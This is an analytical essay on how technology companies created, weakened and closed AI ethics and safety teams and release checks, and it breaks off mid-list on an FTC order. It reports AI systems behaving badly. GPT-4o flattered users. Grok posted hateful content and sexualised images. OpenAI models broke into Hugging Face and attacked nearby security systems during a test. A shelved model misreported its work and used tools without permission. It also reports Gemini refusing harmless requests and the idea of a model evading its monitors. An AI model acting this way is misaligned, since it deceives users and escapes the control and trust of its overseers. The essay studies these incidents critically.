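Microsoft's reviewers have written rules about which projects must come to them, but specialist teams usually don't. These teams test software for bias, think through how people might misuse it and do research, then try to persuade the rest of the company to act on what they find.

Microsoft's ethics and society team, which was separate from its Office of Responsible AI, had the job of showing product designers how to apply the office's principles and writing rules where none existed. A former employee recalled in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that colleagues would read the principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The team created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product could do.

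### Influence without authority

A specialist ethics or safety team has influence if it sees products early, if senior managers support it, or if its members can publish their findings. The company can withdraw any of these.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to ethics staff, but conflict arose when their advice would delay a launch, because product managers controlled the time and money needed to follow it. Interviewees had the most success when they saw a product at the design stage, but teams often came to them after training a model, when little time remained to change it.

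Some managers never consulted their company's ethics team. Academics had repeatedly criticised one large company's algorithms for racial bias, but a director there said he had never needed its fairness team because the company was well managed and ethical problems "rarely surface".

Ethics staff lacked authority, so they relied on tact. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers build a better product. This approach is sensible when the safer product is also the better one, but it leaves the ethics team with few arguments when safety costs money. A former intern described trying to show that a platform would lose more by ignoring a harm than by accepting less user activity. He never saw evidence strong enough to win that argument.

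Frequent reorganisations made all this harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months. If a team's influence depends mainly on personal relationships, a reorganisation can destroy much of it even if the team still exists.

Ali and colleagues concluded that policy, practice and results were decoupled at these companies, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. But they rejected the view that ethics teams are only for show. Products did change, though inconsistently, when the right people cared. The interviewees may not be typical, since many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined, often because of confidentiality agreements.

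These teams are easy to close. Usually no law requires them, and a manager can end one without dismissing anyone by moving its members to other jobs. Like review boards, they get little credit for the failures they prevent, and their written warnings can embarrass the company if they come out in a lawsuit.

### Where the teams came from

Scandals helped ethics staff get attention. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 and found that disastrous media coverage was the most common spur to action. Some interviewees raised the possibility of a scandal in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

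Companies did not always need a public failure to create a full-time team. More than half of the interviewees worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 of the 26 did it on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after such volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. These companies were reacting to near misses that outsiders did not know about.

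The table lists the best-known teams that companies closed or reorganised.

| Team | Purpose or origin | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI | Research on bias and other harms | Lost both leaders between December 2020 and February 2021; the group continued under new management |
| Meta Responsible Innovation (about two dozen people) | Finding possible harms in new products | Disbanded in September 2022; most members moved to product teams |
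| Twitter machine-learning ethics | Research on the effects of Twitter's algorithms | Closed in November 2022 |
| Microsoft ethics and society (about 30 people in 2020) | Applying AI principles to product design | Cut to about seven people in October 2022 and closed in March 2023 |
| Meta Responsible AI | Began as a group set up after the Cambridge Analytica scandal | Split up in November 2023; most members moved to generative AI products |
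| OpenAI Superalignment | Controlling AI much more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 after ten months |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | Dissolved in October 2024 |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment (six or seven people) | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Dissolved in February 2026 |
| OpenAI Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

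Meta's Responsible AI team has the clearest link to a scandal. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's technology chief then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who ran one of the company's AI groups, to study how its algorithms affected society. That work grew into the Responsible AI team. The scandal was about data rather than AI, so even this team is only an indirect example of one produced by an AI incident.

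OpenAI created its safety teams because of what its founders and staff believed about future AI, not in response to a public failure. The teams' history can help show whether safety teams last, but not whether incidents lead companies to create them.

### Twitter's cropping tool

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's software for cropping photo previews often seemed to select white faces over Black ones. They posted long images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which would appear in the preview. Twitter apologised and said it had found no racial or gender bias in its tests before release.

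Twitter's machine-learning ethics team repeated the tests more carefully. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Rakova's co-authors, became the team's director in early 2021. In May the team reported that the tool favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points relative to equal treatment, and women over men by 8. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. Twitter began showing ordinary photos uncropped in its phone apps, and that summer it ran a contest that paid outsiders to find other biases in the cropping software.

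This was a much better response than Google's block on the word "gorilla". Twitter published measurements, questioned whether it needed the feature and let outsiders look for more faults. It probably gave up little by dropping automatic cropping, though. The team's most awkward finding for the company, reported in October 2021, was that Twitter's ranking algorithm boosted right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries studied.

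The team's best-known project came from the cropping dispute, but it is unclear whether the dispute led Twitter to create the team. Twitter presented its wider responsible machine learning programme seven months after the complaints, when other technology companies already had similar groups.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and closed the team within days, around the time he dismissed about half of the company's staff. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that the team's members had expected this and rushed to publish months of research before the takeover. The change of owner was clearly the main cause of the closure, and it would probably have ended the team however well it had worked.

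### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

At Google, the scandal was about the ethics team itself. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the Gender Shades audit, led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the bias they absorb from training text. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

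Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google ended her employment immediately. It called this a resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru had criticised its diversity efforts.

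Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a protest letter. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The team still existed afterwards, under Marian Croak, and Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused. But the dispute had shown that managers could stop the team from publishing a paper under Google's name about one of the company's most important technologies. Platformer reported that several other senior people then left. When ChatGPT brought wide press coverage of the risks of large language models two years later, the team had already lost the two people who had built it.

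### Layoffs and the hurry to ship

The closures of 2022 and 2023 came during layoffs across the technology industry, where companies let go of more than 300,000 people from the start of 2022 to March 2023. Bove describes ethics research as one of the first things they cut. Amazon's streaming service Twitch, for example, laid off its ethical AI unit that March.

General layoffs explain only part of what happened at Microsoft. In January 2023 the company announced 10,000 job cuts, less than 5 percent of its workforce, but the ethics and society team lost everyone. The team had already lost most of its members in a reorganisation three months before the announcement. John Montgomery, a vice-president, told staff that he was moving many of them elsewhere because of the pressure from Nadella and Scott. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures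 remain the same".

The cuts to these teams began before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By then Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, Musk had closed Twitter's team, and Microsoft had reduced its own to about seven people. Microsoft was in a hurry even before ChatGPT became a success, because it already had access to OpenAI's technology. The later race may have made it harder to rebuild such teams.

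Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the usual life cycle of these teams, based on Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritises their work for a while. Then executives lose interest and funding shrinks. Some of the staff protest in public, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation while saying that its work is now everyone's responsibility. This fits Microsoft and Meta fairly well, but Twitter less well, because a new owner ended its team abruptly.

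### OpenAI's teams

OpenAI should have been a safer place for such teams, because its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop powerful AI safely. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. No ethics team at a large technology company is known to have received a comparable public promise of resources.

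The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team computing power, but the team had no way to enforce that promise.

Later that month, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team, led by the chief executive, Sam Altman, with the same charge as the Superalignment team. It was not really a successor, though, because it was a committee of the board that made recommendations on safety decisions, while the Superalignment team had done technical research.

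The AGI Readiness team ended that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Mission Alignment's closure in 2026 matters less here, because the team mostly explained the company's purpose and did not test models.

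Former employees can speak more freely than current ones. Fortune (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of a California AI safety bill in 2024 that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith". Such criticism is a form of influence, but it does not replace the work they did inside the company.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

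The case for such a merger is reasonable because safety researchers need access to unreleased models and computing power, and a research leader controls both. The drawback is that one person must now answer for progress on new models and for the warnings that could slow it.

### Did OpenAI close Preparedness?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to work out whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone launch a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The team's leadership was unstable. OpenAI moved the first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Quiñonero Candela, who had started the work that became Meta's Responsible AI team, later took over, then stepped down in 2025.

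On August 17, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts.

| Question | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work? | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity | Research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement |
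| Whom do they report to? | Not covered in the original account | Saachi Jain, whom OpenAI now calls its head of safety |
| Does the team still exist? | No | Yes |
| Why the change? | Streamlining before OpenAI sells shares to the public | Not addressed in its reply |

The two sides agree on most of the facts. OpenAI has divided the work by subject, and apparently nobody lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement is still a team. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

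OpenAI's reply is strongest on reporting lines, because a single head of safety could still combine the different assessments. But OpenAI doesn't name a head of Preparedness in its reply or say who, if anyone, works on the risks as a whole. This matters because the risks can overlap. For instance, a model that is good at breaking into computers might use that skill to avoid the people monitoring it, and specialists in either subject could miss the combination.

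On the test of existence, this seems for now to be a case of succession, since the work continues under people with clear responsibility for it. Authority is harder to judge. The change came only weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which is awkward for the claim that incidents build institutions. But a company that had learned from the incident might well want to coordinate its risk assessments better, and might think that direct control by subject experts would achieve this.

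### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety staff around the start of October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and did not connect them to METR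 or the break-in.

The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that it told him this only verbally. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff never carried out her request to remove the access.
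- Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies.

In the letter, the three researchers also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's newest model to the news site The Information. They feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending or restricting outside auditors' work. OpenAI replied that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

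Nobody outside the company can tell who is right without seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't publish for legal reasons, and the three have an interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers. But Wang's account, if accurate, describes a failure to remove her access at least as much as misconduct on her part.

In both this case and Mitchell's at Google, the company dismissed a prominent researcher for mishandling information during a dispute about safety or ethics work. People in these jobs handle unusually sensitive material and often have to discuss some of it with outsiders, so they can more easily break a rule, and a company can more easily find one they have broken. A written list of what staff may tell an auditor would protect both the staff and the company.

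The dismissals could make others more cautious, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them. The three said that current employees had become afraid to speak. Ali's interviewees had described the same fear years earlier. One had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw "no protections in place" for himself.

### Does the work move into product teams?

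When companies close a central team, they usually say its members now work more closely with the people who build the products. Meta told Bove that most of the Responsible Innovation staff were still at the company and had moved to product teams. Microsoft said "hundreds" of its employees worked on AI ethics. In October 2022, about five months before Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, Montgomery told the team that it was "evolving" rather than going away.

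Having ethicists sit with the engineers can work well. They see a product from the beginning, as Ali's interviewees wanted, and a central team of seven could never have covered all of Microsoft. In the Rakova study, some of the more advanced organisations had spread responsibility across several teams and held each team to its commitments.

But in the same study, ethics staff inside product teams said they often had to express the value of their work in clicks or new users, measures that may have nothing to do with that value. They may also answer to the manager whose launch they would have to delay, so they can easily end up as ordinary members of the product team.

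A company that wanted to prove its reply could publish a few facts a year after the move:

- How many of the transferred people still spend most of their time on ethics or safety.
- Who sets their goals and decides on their promotions.
- Whether they can take an objection past the product manager.
- Which launches they have delayed or changed.

Microsoft comes closest to providing this. It kept its Office of Responsible AI and has published figures on its staff and reviews. These figures make it hard to argue that closing the ethics and society team ended Microsoft's work on responsible AI. But they don't show whether anyone took over the team's job of helping designers early on, and Microsoft has not said how many of its responsible-AI staff could delay a launch.

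Product teams should also be compared with a real central team rather than an ideal one. In 2022, Microsoft's former ethics and society team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly. It suggested blocking artists' names as prompts and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo. On either account, the team could not make Microsoft adopt its proposals, so moving its members may have reduced protection less than the headlines implied.

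The evidence from Meta is thinner and mostly consists of the company's assurances. In early 2023 Meta said responsible AI remained a priority and that it had already moved the staff closer to product design. By November it had split up the Responsible AI team, and most of its members went to work on generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development across the company, but checking whether they did would require something like the four facts above.

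OpenAI has at least named the person in charge of its divided Preparedness work. It could resolve much of the remaining doubt by saying who combines the separate findings before a model is released and what happens when that person objects.

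## Checks that can stop a release

A release gate gives someone the power to stop a launch. Microsoft's ethics and society team could warn that an image tool would copy living artists' styles, but it couldn't stop the tool's launch.

### The parts of a gate

A complete release check has a test, a threshold for failing it, someone who decides whether to release, a rule for overriding a failure, and a record of what happened. A weakness in any of these can let a bad product through.

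Tests find only the problems they are designed to find, and companies mostly look for problems they already know about. Tests also go out of date. In 2026 OpenAI checked whether a new model, Astra, could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that test material had got into the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

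The threshold is the result that counts as a failure. A company that sets it after seeing the scores can choose one the model passes. A threshold of "no worse than the last model" lets an old fault persist indefinitely.

The person who decides whether to release a product may also want it launched. Google's senior executives approved Bard during the rush to answer ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, involves more people. Under the 2025 version, a group of internal safety advisers makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can review the decision. An executive who is also responsible for sales normally still makes the final decision.

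Companies will sometimes launch a product that failed a test, and a good check requires whoever allows the launch to sign a written reason. Companies can more easily avoid the check altogether by calling the launch an experiment, a small update or a limited trial. Microsoft, for instance, ran a small test of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it.

Without a record, nobody can tell afterwards whether a product passed, failed or skipped the check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. These documents would be based on the "safety case" used in aviation and nuclear power, a structured argument from evidence about how risky a system is. OpenAI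 called this a goal and said AI developers would struggle to be as rigorous as those industries.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat (2025) described user reports that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

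OpenAI had made the problem worse in training. It trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI thought this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check.

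The update went through several checks, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out in unusual detail:

- Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and made-up facts, though it used those results more to track progress than to stop releases.
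- Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
- A small share of users tried the update in a comparison with the existing version, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not turned that work into a launch check. It did discourage sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

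The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and the doubts of some expert testers. It launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since a vague feeling is weak grounds for holding back an update that users like. The user trial was a poor check for flattery, because OpenAI had also trained the model partly on what users liked, and a flattering model would do well in both the training and the trial.

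OpenAI's process for undoing a launch worked much better than its process for preventing one. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and monitored how people used the update over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the hidden instructions that guide the model, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

On May 2, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour as a possible reason to block any launch. The rule covers deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality, and applies even if the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. OpenAI also said it would:

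- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- explain the known limitations of even minor updates.

These promises address the missing test and the habit of treating an update as too small for a full review. OpenAI did not say who would decide when testers' judgments again conflict with the numbers.

### Did OpenAI use the new rule?

OpenAI kept the promise about testing. Its August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included measurements of sycophancy, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deceiving users and obeying restrictions. However, a published score shows only that OpenAI ran a test, not that a bad score would have stopped the release.

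In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download. According to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), Sam Altman was concerned about misuse and about being unable to take a model back once people have copies. These concerns, rather than the new rule, led to the delay. OpenAI released the model the next month.

By September 2026 OpenAI had also moved some checks earlier. At Astra's launch, it described an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff began using it. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Testing before internal use makes sense for models that can act on computers, because they can do damage before any customer has access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers separate precautions for research, internal use and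 public release.

The first launch known to have failed on behaviour was in September 2026, nearly 17 months after the promise. OpenAI may have delayed other launches privately, or fixed problems before setting a launch date.

### Gemini's images of people

On February 22, 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Google had tuned the system to show people of varied backgrounds but had not accounted for requests where variety made no sense, such as pictures of German soldiers in 1943. The system had also become overcautious and refused some harmless requests.

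Sundar Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, stronger testing and technical fixes. Another executive said Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on.

Demis Hassabis had expected Gemini to be generating pictures of people again within weeks, but the feature returned only in late August 2024, with a newer image model and at first only for paying users. It would not make realistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Google went six months without a feature its competitors offered, which is good evidence that someone was enforcing a standard for this product. The disadvantage was moderate because Gemini could still draw everything else.

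Google has shown less sign of improving its launch process across the company. In May 2024, less than three months after Pichai's promise, it put AI-written summaries at the top of search results for all American users. Some told people to put glue on pizza or eat a small rock every day. Google said it had tested the summaries extensively before launch. It then made more than a dozen changes. It had apparently not tested enough for joke posts and strange questions, which are both common in search.

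In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without the usual report on its safety tests, explaining that the release was experimental, and published a report about three weeks later. Google had also called Bard an experiment two years earlier, so using that label to avoid a full review seems to have remained possible after the Gemini scandal. Google reorganised its responsibility staff in April 2024, but that doesn't establish who, if anyone, gained the power to refuse a launch.

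### Grok's repeated failures

If scandals lead AI companies to create checks that can stop a release, we would expect xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to have one. Its chatbot, Grok, also posts publicly on his social network, X.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and said someone had bypassed its review process. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update that had reactivated old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

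From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

| What xAI promised or introduced | Date | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
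| Nobody can change Grok's instructions without review | May 2025 | The July update reactivated harmful instructions, so the review either missed that code or approved it |
| Publishing Grok's instructions | May 2025 | xAI did this, and outsiders spotted a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims, but publication could not stop the posts |
| Staff monitoring Grok's answers at all hours | May 2025 | The faulty July update stayed active for about 16 hours |
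| Blocking hate speech before Grok posts it | July 2025 | In November Grok repeated a Holocaust denial claim in French |
| Removing the old code and rebuilding that part of the system | July 2025 | No known repeat of the same fault |
| Limiting image generation on X to paying users | January 2026 | Paying users could continue, and Grok's separate website still offered free editing |
| Blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothes | January 2026 | In February Reuters reporters still got sexualised images in most of their attempts |

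Some of these measures were real, and the later failures don't prove that xAI abandoned any of them, since a filter for hateful text would not catch a bikini picture. But nearly all of them dealt with the previous failure, and none was a general check that a new feature had to pass before launch. Such a check should have caught the image problem easily. In August 2025 a reporter found that xAI's video tool would produce topless clips of Taylor Swift without an explicit request for nudity, so the company had months of warning before it made photo editing easy on X.

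xAI's timetable after the July posts is also revealing. The company launched its next major model, Grok 4, the day after they appeared, and published no safety report with it. If anyone at xAI had the power to delay a launch, this was an obvious time to use it.

Part of the explanation may be that Musk sold Grok as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its competitors. A release check at xAI would have had to stop things that he considered part of the product's appeal. Public embarrassment gave the company a reason to fix particular outputs, but not to let an employee overrule him.

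### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's framework contains a more developed gate, at least for catastrophic risks. In cybersecurity its top threshold is "Critical", and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

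On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, it decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The evidence came from both experts and automated tests. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In another, it combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's account to full control. During the test on 20 recent flaws, it found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

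The framework required OpenAI to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself. To prevent criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. On tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and at first offered the most advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers.

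To contain harmful actions by Astra itself, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and behaviour and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review the action before Astra continues. For developers who use the model through their own software, the task stops instead. OpenAI warned customers that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

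Astra went on sale as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning. A limited set of organisations got access first, and other paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The Critical threshold made OpenAI add safeguards but did not forbid a launch, and OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were good enough. The company had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion quickly. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, as was Anthropic, which insisted it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the threshold delayed OpenAI by some weeks and made the product more annoying to use, which a decoupled policy would not have done. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called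 it possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) described the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

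OpenAI shelved a new model that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said the model had become worse than its predecessor because it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

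Jain explained the decision in public, but it is unclear whether Jain made it or advised someone more senior. If the head of safety can refuse to release a flagship model, OpenAI has given the job real authority, whereas a decision by Altman would have depended on his priorities at the time.

OpenAI released two other 6.1 models, Sol and Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced the shelved model, came out on November 17. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High, the level below, for biological and chemical risks and for the ability to improve AI. OpenAI was thus willing to sell a model with very dangerous abilities if it trusted the safeguards, but not one that misreported its work and exceeded its instructions.

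This is the clearest known case of an AI company using a release gate at a commercial cost. OpenAI gave up launching a more capable model while competing hard for customers. But the cost was limited. OpenAI still had a strong product to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and the replacement arrived about two to seven weeks after the shelved model's planned debut. Business customers also have little use for an agent that lies about finishing a job. A model that was safe for its buyers but dangerous to everyone else would be a harder test of the release gate.

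### Was an incident behind the decision?

Two incidents probably contributed. Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress. Afterwards it promised that deception could block a launch, and deception was one of the two reasons it gave for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. This could be a coincidence, since any company selling AI agents would eventually have to worry about honesty, but OpenAI put the commitment in writing well before keeping it meant holding back a model.

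The break-in at Hugging Face in summer 2026 is closer in time and fits the other reason. OpenAI's models broke in while trying to complete a test, an extreme case of exceeding a task's limits. OpenAI wrote that it paused some training for two weeks afterwards and strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds". It also based a new test on the incident, which gives models a chance to attack nearby security systems when they can't solve a hard task honestly. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

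Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model took part in the break-in, and that OpenAI had since deactivated the unnamed model. Astra was not involved. OpenAI therefore applied what it had learned to models that had caused no scandal, which went further than Google's response of blocking the word "gorilla".

Other pressures also favored shelving the model. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. Shelving a model soon afterwards made Altman's position more believable. In Congress, a bill introduced after the break-in would require companies to be able to shut their models down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A company about to sell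 shares would also not want another break-in just before the sale.

OpenAI also had a framework, a safety staff and a set of tests before the Hugging Face incident. The incident seems to have made an existing release check stricter, whereas xAI had no comparable check and went on fixing one failure at a time. If so, an embarrassing incident is most useful to a company that already employs people who can turn it into a test and block a launch when a model fails.

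## Duties imposed by regulators, courts and settlements

OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its leaders could relax the same release check next year without asking anyone outside the company, which they could not do if the law required the check.

### How an incident becomes a duty

Most cases start with a complaint from a victim, a whistleblower or a reporter. A regulator may then open an investigation, as several did over Grok's sexualised images in early 2026, and demand documents the public has never seen. If the regulator thinks the company broke the law, it can sue or negotiate a settlement. In the United States a settlement is often a consent order, in which the company accepts binding rules, usually without admitting wrongdoing. An outside assessor may check whether the company follows the rules, and the company can be fined if it breaks them.

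The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, generally can't fine a company the first time it deceives customers, but it can seek fines for violating an earlier order. A mild first settlement can therefore become expensive later. Facebook paid nothing when it settled privacy charges with the FTC in 2012, but paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking that settlement.

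An executive can close an ethics team without breaking any rule, but ending a programme that a consent order requires exposes the company to penalties, and the assessor would probably notice. A company can still weaken a duty by meeting its wording with paperwork, or by spending years in court disputing what the regulator may demand. The regulator may also lose staff or interest.

Assessors can fail too. PwC, the accounting firm that assessed Facebook's privacy programme under the 2012 settlement, reported in 2017 that the company's controls were working effectively. During the two years covered by the report, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

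### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

The FTC began investigating Facebook in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal became public. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data, and that it was softer on app developers who were worth money to it. Besides the penalty, which was about a month's revenue, the company accepted a new 20-year order. Its main requirements are:

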